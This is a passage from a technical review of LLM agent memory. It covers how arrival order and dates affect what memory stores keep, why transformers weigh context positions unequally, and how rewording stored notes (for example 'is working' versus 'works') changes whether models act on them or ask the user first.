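Reversing the order isn't a reliable fix either. It helped in the main test because the supporting records usually came early in a user's history, and a program that keeps the last arrival discards early records. Forward processing kept a supporting record for 12% of questions, and reverse processing did so for 64%. When the program kept the first arrival instead, the two figures swapped. Reversal hurt accuracy on the longer histories. With a memory of eight sessions, Luna's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 8.1%, and the largest drop was on questions about facts the user had later updated.

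Xu and colleagues built the compactor to isolate this one failure, so its results are weak evidence of how often working agents lose evidence this way. They also screened the questions, starting with 146 and keeping the 63 for which two readings by a language model agreed that reordering couldn't change the right answer. A third reading by the same model accepted only 25 of the 146. The screening probably didn't create the effect, though, because D was 0.536 for all 146 questions.

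A person who opened the store after forward processing would find an accurate record of the user's later financial activities, but couldn't tell from it that the software had discarded the only account of making the budget. The researchers recommend keeping a trace of the original records through every merge and summary. An inspector could use a trace to see that four records had become one, but would still need the discarded text to know what was lost.

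### Memory designs that depend less on order

Xu and colleagues found much smaller effects in several other designs. A program that kept all records and retrieved them by matching words gave the model identical prompts in both orders for all 589 PersonaMem questions. Another program, which scored each session as it arrived and kept three, gave different prompts for 40 of the 589. A-MEM, which keeps linked notes with tags, produced different tags in the two orders, but its prompts used only the body of each note and were identical.

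A summarising program modelled on MemoChat produced different prompts for all 63 questions, although the underlying sessions changed for only one. The effect on answers was small: D was 0.059 (0.016 to 0.112), about a ninth of the compactor's. When the researchers built one memory per user and reused it for 34 other questions, D was −0.014 (−0.030 to 0.000), indicating no disagreement beyond sampling noise. The summaries apparently kept the information needed to answer the questions, even though their text depended on the order.

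An agent that learns from experience also builds its memory in the order in which it does its tasks. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, tested this with a small model that predicts what will happen next while an agent works, so that software can start the next step early. The small model draws on a memory of earlier tasks, including its own wrong predictions. The researchers ran the tasks in their default order, in random order and grouped by type. These are the percentages of correct predictions with the full memory:

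| Benchmark | Default | Random | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 40.0 | 42.4 | 38.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 33.8 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 27.5 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 19.9 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23.5 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 16.2 | 16.8 | 16.4 |

On ALFWorld, scores varied by 4.4 points across orders, compared with 0.8 points for the same model without memory. Three copies of the model running side by side scored between 40.0% and 41.5%, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the whole 4.4-point spread, although each order was run only once. Li and colleagues suggest that grouping similar tasks left the early memory with less varied examples.

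Memory helped in every order. On ALFWorld it added between 22 and 26 points, depending on the order, while on the two website benchmarks results differed by less than 1 point between orders. The predictions affected only speed, because the software discarded wrong ones and the agent's own actions stayed the same.

### Arrival order and dates

Conversations usually reach the memory software in the order in which they took place. But some may arrive late, and an import or a faulty clock can give records the wrong dates. *StaleBench* (2026) tests both problems on facts that change over time. An overwriting store keeps whichever version arrived last and deletes the earlier one. Another kind of store keeps all versions and ranks the retrieved ones by date. Here are the scores of the best overwriting store and of the one that ranks by date:

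| Store | Order and dates intact | Arrival order shuffled | Dates shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites old versions | 0.979 | 0.472 | 0.979 |
| Keeps all versions, ranks by date | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.484 |

Each store fails when the signal it relies on is wrong, but errors in the other signal don't affect it. The low scores are close to chance. Of the 468 facts, 423 have exactly two versions, so picking one at random would be right about half the time on those. If the other 45 had three versions each, random picking would score 0.484 overall.

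When the dates are wrong, the store still holds both versions, so someone inspecting it can see that they conflict. A store that overwrites entries keeps only the outdated version when records arrive out of order, and nothing in the store contradicts it. When *StaleBench* gave the answering model only an outdated entry like this, the model scored 0.

### Showing finished entries in a different order

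Once the memory entries are final, their order can matter only through the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this separately with the MemoChat-style program by reversing the blocks of memory text within each part of the prompt, without changing the text of any block. They found no clear disagreement beyond sampling noise (D = 0.013, interval −0.010 to 0.040), but accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the blocks reversed (interval 0.4 to 8.0). These results can both be true because D is half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, so small differences add very little to D.

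Order effects in prompts were known before most agents had memory stores. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu and colleagues, 2022), which Xu and colleagues cite, documented them for worked examples, the sample inputs and outputs that show a model how to do a task. *RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) reports that Cobbina and Zhou found gains of up to six points from putting the examples at the start of the prompt. That finding doesn't show which example should come first.

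In a related test, Tomczak gave five small models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, a list of 31 instructions for writing firmware, the low-level code that controls a device. One rule told the model to end every setup function with a call to a function Tomczak had invented, so a model could comply only by reading the rule. Every model usually complied when this was the only instruction. In the full list, compliance depended heavily on how far down the rule appeared, a position effect like those in the previous section.

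Neighbouring instructions also affected whether the models followed the rule. Tomczak moved the rule through the list together with two instructions about output format. Qwen3-8B followed the rule at positions where it had failed with the rule alone when the rule came directly after those two instructions, but not when it came before them. Mistral-7B's average success rate across positions rose from 4% to about 20% when the rule came last in the group. Qwen3-14B already followed the rule at almost every position without the two instructions, so there was little room for improvement.

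Tomczak's explanation, that related instructions make the rule after them stand out more, can't be complete. When only the rule was moved, Qwen3-8B did somewhat better when it was near the two format instructions, and replacing those instructions with neutral text reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. Each result also comes from 20 tasks per position, with a single run for four of the five models. Still, the test shows a dependence that someone checking each rule separately would miss, because neither format instruction mentions the invented function.

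### Two price limits in either order

Suppose the travel assistant's user set a limit of $400 per person for flights in March and raised it to $600 in August. The merging step missed the change, so the store contains both notes. As an illustration, the software could show them in four ways:

```
Undated, newest last
- Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
- Flights must cost no more than $600 per person.

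Undated, newest first
- Flights must cost no more than $600 per person.
- Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.

These memories are dated, and the newest is last:
- [3 March] Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
- [14 August] Flights must cost no more than $600 per person.

Dated, newest first
- [14 August] Flights must cost no more than $600 per person.
- [3 March] Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
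```

The search again returns the $380 flight with a tight connection and the $430 nonstop. If the limit is $600, the nonstop is probably the better choice because the party includes a wheelchair user. If the limit is $400, the assistant can't book the nonstop without asking.

Without dates, a model that ignores order has no way to identify the newer limit. *When Context Changes* (2026) proves this for the general case. Suppose a fact has had m different values, any of which is equally likely to be the latest, and a model chooses among them by content alone. If it picks value i with probability sᵢ, its chance of picking the latest is

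s₁ × 1/m + s₂ × 1/m + … + sₘ × 1/m = 1/m,

because the sᵢ add up to 1. With two limits, the assistant would choose the current one half the time.

A preference for the last entry helps only if the software usually lists the newest note last. Suppose the assistant follows the last limit in the list in 80% of runs. It will be right 80% of the time if the newest note comes last and 20% of the time if it comes first. If the software uses each order equally often, the assistant will be right half the time. OpenAI's travel concierge lists undated notes with the newest first, so an assistant with this preference would apply the old $400 limit in 80% of runs.

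Dates let a model choose correctly in either order, but models differ in how well they use them. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tests models on conflicting sources with different dates, in both orders, though not in an agent's memory. Accuracy was generally higher when the newest source came last. Google's Gemma models remained accurate in both orders. The Qwen3 models also followed the dates very reliably, but some were more sensitive to order. Larger models weren't consistently better.

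The dates also have to be in the model's prompt. In *RaMem*, Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows each memory with its dates, participants and other details. In one test, they retrieved the same memories but removed these details from the final prompt. On questions that depended on time, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.596 to 0.563 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.523 to 0.425 for Qwen3-8B. The missing dates may account for only part of the drop, because the test also removed names, places and topics.

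Instructing a model to prefer the newest entry may help less than developers expect. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), telling the model to use the most recent dated memory raised the share of correct answers from 62.9% to 65.4%. When the system retrieved only current facts, the share was 84.2%. The two models tested were small (3 and 7 billion weights) and fairly old, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. But the gap suggests that removing an outdated entry is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

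### Resolving the conflict before the model sees it

Software can apply its own rule and show the model only one of the two limits, so their order no longer matters. HiCoMER, the memory system in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026), checks retrieved memories for contradictions and keeps the one with higher priority. It prefers a team's memory to an individual's, then a valid memory to an outdated one, and then the more recently maintained memory.

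The outcome then depends on the rule and on the dates it uses. If the software rewrote the March note in September and gave it a new date, a rule that favours the latest date would keep the $400 limit. Someone who read only the final prompt would see one instruction and no sign of a conflict.

Sorting all memories by date has another cost. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares several methods on 130 questions about facts that had changed:

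| Method | Correct answers | Outdated answers | Questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.5% | 36.1% | 130 |
| All memories sorted by date | 50.8% | 0.8% | 72 |
| Language model reranks for recency | 59.2% | 41.5% | 129 |
| Memory that tracks changes over time | 98.5% | 0% | 129 |

Sorting by date nearly eliminated outdated answers, but the model attempted only 72 of the questions. It got about 92% of those right. It probably didn't attempt the others because newer memories about other subjects had pushed the relevant one out of the prompt. The same could happen to the travel assistant if it loads only its six newest notes. Once the store held six newer notes about hotels, seats and meals, neither flight limit would reach the model, although both would still be in the store.

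Some conflicts are harder to detect because the newer memory doesn't mention the older one. *STALE* (2026) tests these implicit conflicts, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. Models that recognized a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information. On one type of conflict, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% when asked directly about the outdated belief, but only 39% when it had to use the new information in a realistic task. An assistant might similarly answer correctly when asked about a user's budget, but then search for flights using the old one.

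Two entries can conflict without one being an updated version of the other. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes updates from incompatible statements and from preferences that apply under different conditions. The note "Flights for the March trip can cost up to $600" belongs to the last kind, because it leaves the general $400 limit in force for other trips. A person can see this whichever note comes first. But a rule that treated the two notes as a contradiction and kept only the newer one would delete the exception or the general limit, whichever the user had mentioned first.

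## Why a transformer weighs positions unequally

Most large language models are transformers, which update each token's representation layer by layer using the representations of other tokens. Each update can use only the token itself and the tokens before it, which favours the start of the context. The model also encodes the distance between tokens, which tends to favour the end. These two features and a third, the residual connection, account fairly well for the average influence of each position in several open-weight models, but the influence of a single memory entry is much harder to predict.

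### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From each vector, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. In a process called attention, the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector.

Write qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ for the query, key and value of the token in position i, and d for the length of the query. The score of token j for token i is

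sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)).

The layer then combines the values in these proportions, giving aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ. The sums stop at token i because a rule called the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. During training the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, and the mask hides the token being predicted. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and large models have dozens of layers.

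Without the mask, nothing in these formulas would depend on position. Shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the last token's result unchanged, and the model couldn't distinguish "hotel before flight" from "flight before hotel". A language model therefore needs some sensitivity to position.

### How stacked layers favour early tokens

Suppose a context has three tokens, and each attends equally to every token the mask allows. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three. After one layer, each of the three tokens has a weight of 1/3 in token 3.

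In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each token, but the first layer has already mixed them. Half of token 2 now comes from token 1, and so does a third of token 3. The weights in token 3 become

- token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18
- token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18
- token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18.

Token 1 gains weight because it can reach token 3 by three routes, while token 3 can reach itself by only one. After ten layers, token 1 would have 99.8% of the weight. This calculation leaves out everything a layer does apart from attention weighting.

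In a long context, most early tokens gain weight over the first layers and then lose it. The invented travel assistant's spending limit was about 600 tokens into a context of 60,000. With equal attention, a token there would have about 19 times an equal share of the weight after five layers, but less than 1% of an equal share after 16, because nearly all the weight would have moved to even earlier tokens.

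### How distance pushes the other way

Most models also add a signal for position. One of the simplest methods, ALiBi, lowers each score in proportion to distance, so sᵢⱼ becomes sᵢⱼ − m(i − j). If m is about 0.69, each step back halves a token's weight. Each head can have its own m, so some heads can attend mainly to nearby tokens while others attend across the whole context.

The table shows the percentage weight of each token in token 3 under three patterns of attention. In the last pattern, half the heads have no penalty, and the other half have a penalty so large that they attend only to the current token. The calculation averages the heads.

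| Attention pattern | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Equal | 2 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Each step back halves the weight | 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| Each step back halves the weight | 2 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 32.7 |
| Half the heads equal, half on the current token | 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Half the heads equal, half on the current token | 2 | 31.9 | 23.6 | 44.4 |
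| Half the heads equal, half on the current token | 20 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

With mixed heads, two layers produce a U-shaped distribution of weight. The mask raises the first token's weight, and the heads that attend only to the current token preserve the last token's. But a mask and a distance penalty don't always produce this shape. When every head halves the weight with each step back, the middle token ends up with slightly more weight than either end.

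Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a general version of this second pattern in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. With the same penalty m throughout, the cumulative weight peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens before the current one, where t is the number of layers after the first. More layers move the peak towards the start of the context, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

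Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, instead of a fixed penalty. RoPE takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles affects the score, and that difference depends on how far apart the tokens are. For two tokens Δ positions apart, the score is proportional to

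Σₚ [cₚ cos(ωₚΔ) + gₚ sin(ωₚΔ)].

Here ωₚ is the speed at which pair p turns, and cₚ and gₚ depend on the contents of the query and key.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 64 pairs per head, the fastest completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest would need about 49 million. Once a pair has completed a turn, its angle no longer consistently indicates distance. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, calculate that with these settings about 53 pairs still give a consistent signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000. By the same formula, 27 would at 60,000 tokens, roughly the distance between the travel assistant's spending limit and its booking.

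But RoPE doesn't always favour nearby tokens. Depending on cₚ and gₚ, a pair's contribution can be largest at a nonzero distance. Wu and colleagues proved that RoPE weakens attention with distance, but only under narrow conditions. Their main result covers only the slowest-rotating pair, assumes that the query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and requires the whole context to fit within half a turn. Half a turn is about 31,000 tokens at the speed they consider typical. Even under these conditions, attention weakens much more gradually than with ALiBi.

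### Collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues also proved that the shift towards token 1 doesn't require equal attention. Let Pₜ(i, j) be the cumulative weight of token j in token i after t further layers. For every token after the first,

Pₜ(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As t grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so all the weight ends up on token 1.

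The proof relies on the fact that softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. If every permitted weight is at least ε, each layer moves at least that fraction of the remaining weight to token 1. That weight never returns, because token 1 attends only to itself. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. If the mask instead lets every token attend to the first K tokens, those K tokens share the weight.

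The theorem assumes that the matrices producing queries and keys stay within a fixed size, and that repeatedly transforming the values doesn't make the vectors grow without limit. It also assumes a network with one head per layer and nothing but attention. Real transformers have many heads, further processing after each attention step, and residual connections.

A residual connection adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token's own signal carries forward. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, object that large pretrained models don't show the predicted collapse, and they attribute the difference largely to this connection. They describe layer t by

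Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ,

where Aₜ holds the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λₜ is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Setting λₜ to 1 removes the residual connection and restores the earlier theory.

A residual connection isn't enough to prevent collapse, though. With equal attention and λ fixed at 1/2, the three-token example gives the same numbers as the mixed heads in the table, with a U-shape after two layers but 99.4% of the weight on token 1 after 20. Under similar limits on the size of the matrices, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + …. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, each token keeps some of its own weight, but if it grows without limit, as it does for any constant λ above zero, the weight still collapses onto token 1.

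Real models have a finite number of layers, so neither limit fully describes their behaviour, which depends on how strongly attention mixes tokens in each layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate this strength, λₜ, by comparing the size of each layer's attention output with that of the vectors it is added to. In their account, the mask shifts weight towards the start, while residual connections and any encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. Together, these effects often produce a U-shape, but the researchers also construct a three-token case in which the middle token gets 84% of the weight.

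### How well the theory matches real models

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much the probability of a model's predicted next token responded to small changes in each input token. They averaged the results over many texts to get one influence profile per model. They tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 176 billion weights, on each of three collections of text.

They calculated the error in each predicted profile as the average distance its weight would have to move to match the measured profile. As a fraction of the context's length, the error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2, and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. In their 256-token contexts, the error was about 158 tokens for the attention-only theory and 23 with the measured values.

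The match also held when the researchers measured influence by blanking out one token at a time. The average distance was then 0.10, and the two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06. At 2,048 tokens, the version with measured λ still did best for all ten models, though for two of the older ones its advantage over a fixed λ was only 0.01 or 0.02.

In a more demanding test, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted the effect from measurements of the unmodified model. The theory predicted more influence at the start of the input when attention was stronger and more at the end when it was weaker. All 24 changes across six models went in the predicted direction, but most were smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

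The evidence that architecture alone causes the profile is strongest for the five models that use ALiBi. For those, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured λ. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which rotates the content, so they used attention patterns averaged over real texts. Those patterns include what the models learned in training.

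### Attention sinks

In many transformers, the first token receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that attracts a lot of attention but contributes little information. It reports that in models such as LLaMA, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads.

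One explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the head has to put the surplus weight on some token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is a natural place for it, because every later token can attend to the first token and no other token changes it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also traces the first token's special status to the fact that no other token changes it. Later tokens average several value vectors, which evens out their numbers, while the first token keeps its own and so stands out.

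Much of this attention has little effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five open-weight models, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a token whose value vector is a tenth of the typical length, that token contributes 0.06 of a typical length to the sum, while the tokens that receive the other 40% can contribute up to 0.40.

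*Contribution Weights* (2026) found that, in a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention on average. Its share was 15% when the measure included the length of the value vectors, and 24% when it also included their direction.

Researchers disagree about what the sink does. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one view that the sink lets a head do almost nothing, and another that it carries information about the whole input, at least in models that process images and text. Either way, a memory entry near the top of the prompt wouldn't gain the sink's share of attention, because the first token is usually a special marker or the start of the system prompt.

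### Measurements layer by layer

The theory of Wu and colleagues predicts more primacy as layers accumulate, but Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, report more recency. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts one word at a time, so the same words appeared in every position. For each layer of four models, the newest of which was Llama-3-8B, they estimated how much each position contributed to predicting the next word.

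In early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. In the final layer, almost everything depended on the last word. The extra weight on the first words (primacy) was weaker and faded after the early layers. Scrambling the words of one text left the profiles almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. Windows of 50 words showed a clearer dip in the middle.

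These results are compatible with the theory because the two approaches measure different things. Wu and colleagues trace weight back to the original tokens, while Rahimi and colleagues measure the importance of each position's vector inside a given layer. A transformer computes its prediction from the last position's final vector, so all the importance must be at that position by the end. By then, that vector contains information that earlier layers collected from the rest of the context, including any memory.

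### The role of training data

A model can also learn to favour certain positions. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a final query. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. When the match was first in some training examples and last in the rest, two-layer networks with RoPE or another explicit position encoding developed a U-shaped bias, favouring both ends over the middle. Training with the match always first, always in the middle or always last didn't produce this pattern.

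Ordinary text might have a similar effect if writers tend to put important information at the beginning and end, but Wu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how strong that tendency is. Rahimi and colleagues cite Salvatore and colleagues, who attribute the U-shape largely to the demands of retrieving information during training. If so, different training could reduce it without a change to the architecture.

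An uneven average influence across positions needn't make a model worse at finding a fact in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but in the 20-document test described earlier, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in English varied little across positions. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different versions of the model and very different tasks.

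### Changing the encoded distance

If models neglect relevant text because the encoding places it far from the question, shortening that distance should help, even if the words stay where they are. Zhang, Ping and colleagues tested this with a method they call QGPM. The model processes the prompt once, and the software ranks each sentence by how strongly selected attention heads match it to the question. The model then processes the prompt again with altered positions. Irrelevant text takes up less distance on the fast-turning pairs, so relevant sentences before it move closer to the question. The slow pairs keep the original positions, and the model's weights don't change.

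QGPM raised average accuracy over five tasks by 2.4 to 8.9 points on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B on three of the tasks, averaged over context lengths. In the first task, the question shares few words with the fact that answers it. In the second, the model must list every value stored under one name.

| Method | Fact with few shared words | All values under a name | Question answering |
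|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.5 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| STRING (same position changes for any question) | 33.1 | 76.6 | 79.4 |
| Relevant passages moved next to the question | 39.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| All but five passages deleted | 41.1 | 91.1 | 80.6 |
| QGPM | 46.1 | 93.4 | 80.4 |
| QGPM with the evidence marked by hand | 47.3 | 93.9 | 81.6 |

QGPM doesn't change the text or the model's weights, so its gains show that position encoding affects whether a model finds information. Distance may not be the only cause, because the method also uses relevance to decide what to change and blurs the word order of irrelevant text, which may make that text less distracting. Moving or deleting passages produced a large part of the same gain. The main results are broken down by task and length, not by the position of the evidence, so they don't establish that performance improved more for evidence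 in the middle than at the ends.

Something other than distance also limits performance in long contexts. Accuracy on the first task was still only about 35% at 32,000 tokens with the evidence marked by hand. Question-answering performance hardly changed on any of the four models, and even marking the evidence added only 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

### From average influence to one decision

The structural theory predicts each position's average influence in a given model, and whether that average rises or falls when attention becomes stronger or weaker. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between this average and accuracy on actual tasks to future work. Their measurements also stop at 2,048 tokens, well below the travel assistant's 60,000.

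Content can easily outweigh position in a particular case. Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to 60,000 tokens and a higher score to one token in the spending limit. If the gap is ln 60,000, or about 11, that token gets half the head's attention. A direct question about the limit may produce a gap that large wherever the note appears, while a list of fares may not. The theory averages over these differences and over the effects of wording.

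Even a correct influence profile for one prompt wouldn't show which flight the assistant will book. It measures how much each token changes the next-token prediction, but not whether that token makes the $430 flight more or less likely. The model also generates many tokens to make a booking. If it writes "the limit is $400" while reasoning, that sentence is then in the context, close to the decision, and the original note's position may matter much less. Whether the model writes that sentence depends on the request, the search results and, if the agent samples its responses, chance.

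## The wording of a stored note

Writer models often change "I'm working at Corvida" to "The user works at Corvida", which drops a hint that the job may be temporary. Some reader models then check the note less before acting on it, while others behave the same with either verb form. Deleting a word such as "probably" can have a larger effect.

### How writers change the verb

English speakers can present a job as ongoing with the progressive ("I am working at Corvida") or as a settled state with the simple present ("I work at Corvida"). Linguists call this difference aspect. The progressive only hints that a job isn't settled, because someone might use it for a job they have held for 20 years.

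Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, built a benchmark called LAPSE to test whether the hint survives in a model's notes. They wrote pairs of user statements that differed only in verb form, one progressive and one simple present. They put each statement into the same short dated conversation and asked a model to write notes about the user. The pairs covered eight kinds of fact, including workplaces, cars, lodgings and evening classes. In the planned test, three models changed the progressive statement to the simple present and kept the other statement in the simple present in 210 of 381 pairs. They never did the reverse. Across all 11 models tested, this happened in 722 of 1,397 pairs, and the reverse never occurred.

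The researchers also ran three memory systems that developers can install: mem0, which extracts short facts; Graphiti, which stores facts in a graph; and Letta's. The table shows how many statements lost their progressive form.

| Writer | Statements flattened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, plain instruction | 87 of 128 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, plain instruction | 71 of 128 | 55% |
| GLM-5.2, plain instruction | 52 of 125 | 42% |
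| mem0 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 of 128 | 38% |
| mem0 with Gemini 3 Flash | 15 of 128 | 12% |
| Graphiti with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 of 95 | 49% |
| Letta with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 of 90 | 69% |

The losses depended on the kind of fact as well as the writer. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened all 16 statements about lodgings, while Luna flattened none. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as its writer, mem0 kept the progressive in all 16 of those statements but deleted "at the moment" from all 16 versions that contained the phrase.

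Panthi and colleagues had planned to count a note as a loss if it kept the progressive but added "currently". They dropped this from their definition after two of them checked a sample of notes by hand and the check didn't support it. The original definition gives 244 losses and no reversals in the planned test, so the change doesn't affect the conclusion. Real statements from chat logs and older benchmarks also lost the progressive, though the plain "I'm working" form lost it only in a minority of cases.

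The study doesn't establish why writers do this. One simple explanation is house style, since notes are usually in the third-person simple present and putting everything into that form would produce the same one-way loss. Some instructions also discourage writers from keeping the original words. For example, a memory-writing prompt in *PSD* (2026) forbids copying text directly from the conversation.

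### What readers do with the two verbs

Panthi and colleagues next showed three models a one-line note, the date of the note, and a current date eight months later. Each model rated how likely the fact was to still be true, from 0 to 100. The progressive notes scored lower than their simple-present counterparts by 31.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 18.5 for GLM-5.2 and 16.1 for Luna. For comparison, DeepSeek's rating of the same note varied by about 5 points between calls.

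The researchers also edited notes that mem0 had written, changing only the verb form. Changing 57 notes from the progressive to the simple present raised the three models' ratings by 18 to 37 points, and changing 37 notes the other way lowered them by 6 to 14 points. So the verb form alone affects the ratings, at least in this format.

These rating tests were exploratory, and a model can change its estimate without changing what it does. A planned test measured actions. The model received one dated note, a request, and two tools. One tool completed the request using the remembered value, and the other asked the user to confirm the value first. The instructions were to act if the value could be relied on as current and to ask if it might be out of date. The test used 120 facts with two or three phrasings of the request, for 291 pairs per model.

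| Reader | Age of note | Acted on "works" | Acted on "is working" | Acted on "works" only | Acted on "is working" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 187 | 116 | 91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 135 | 114 | 23 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 155 | 144 | 30 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 169 | 191 | 34 | 56 |

GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. GLM-5.2 treated the two notes differently in 110 pairs, acting without asking only on the "works" note in 91 and only on the "is working" note in 19. Noise alone would split those pairs about evenly, and the actual split is nearly seven standard deviations from even. Several pairs share a fact, so that figure overstates the evidence, but counting each fact once still gives a split of 54 to 9.

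The researchers had decided in advance that the GLM-5.2 result would determine whether their prediction held. The test repeated a smaller planned test of 69 pairs, which had narrowly missed significance after correction. It reused those 69 facts, but the 51 new facts showed the same pattern, at 48 to 13. Gemini 3 Flash also passed, with a much smaller gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

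Kimi K2.6 tended to do the opposite. The researchers added it after the main test, and its result (p = 0.026, uncorrected) is the weakest of those that reached significance. Three other readers gave no usable comparison, because GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about nearly every note at least a month old and Gemma 4 31B acted on every note.

The researchers chose the note's age separately for each reader in the table, avoiding ages at which it nearly always acted or nearly always asked. The gaps therefore show the verb's effect when a model is close to undecided, and they would probably be smaller across a working agent's notes.

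An earlier planned test, which gave the models no separate tool for asking, found no effect of the verb. The models used at least 97% of old facts, including almost every fact whose stated end month had already passed. A model that ignores "until March" is unlikely to respond to a change of verb. Whether a note's wording matters can therefore depend on the choices the agent's software offers when it acts.

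### A reasonable reading or an arbitrary one

Much of this sensitivity looks reasonable. "Is working" and "works" differ slightly in meaning, and after eight months a careful human assistant might be more likely to check the first.

The difference between readers can be reasonable too. Suppose a fact still holds with probability p, asking the user costs c, and acting on a false fact costs L. Acting then costs (1 − p)L on average, so a sensible assistant acts without asking only if

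p > 1 − c/L.

If a mistake is five times as bad as asking a question, an assistant should act only when its confidence in a note is above a threshold of 80%. An assistant that is 85% confident in a note saying "works" and 65% confident in one saying "is working" should therefore act on the first and ask about the second. If a mistake is only twice as bad, it should act on both, and if a mistake is 20 times as bad, it should ask about both. Luna fits this last case, because it rated progressive notes 16 points lower but asked either way. Gemma may have a low threshold, although the researchers didn't collect its ratings.

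GLM-5.2 also acted on fewer notes as they aged, which is sensible. In the trial runs, it acted on nearly all one-month-old notes, and slightly more often on those in the progressive. At three months it acted on 59 of 69 simple-present notes and 50 progressive ones, and at eight months on 38 and 28. In the main test, 57 of the net 72 pairs that made up its gap between the two verb forms were about taking a ceramics class or lecturing at a college as an affiliate. Both arrangements often end within a year, so GLM-5.2 may have combined the verb form with information from its training about classes and temporary posts.

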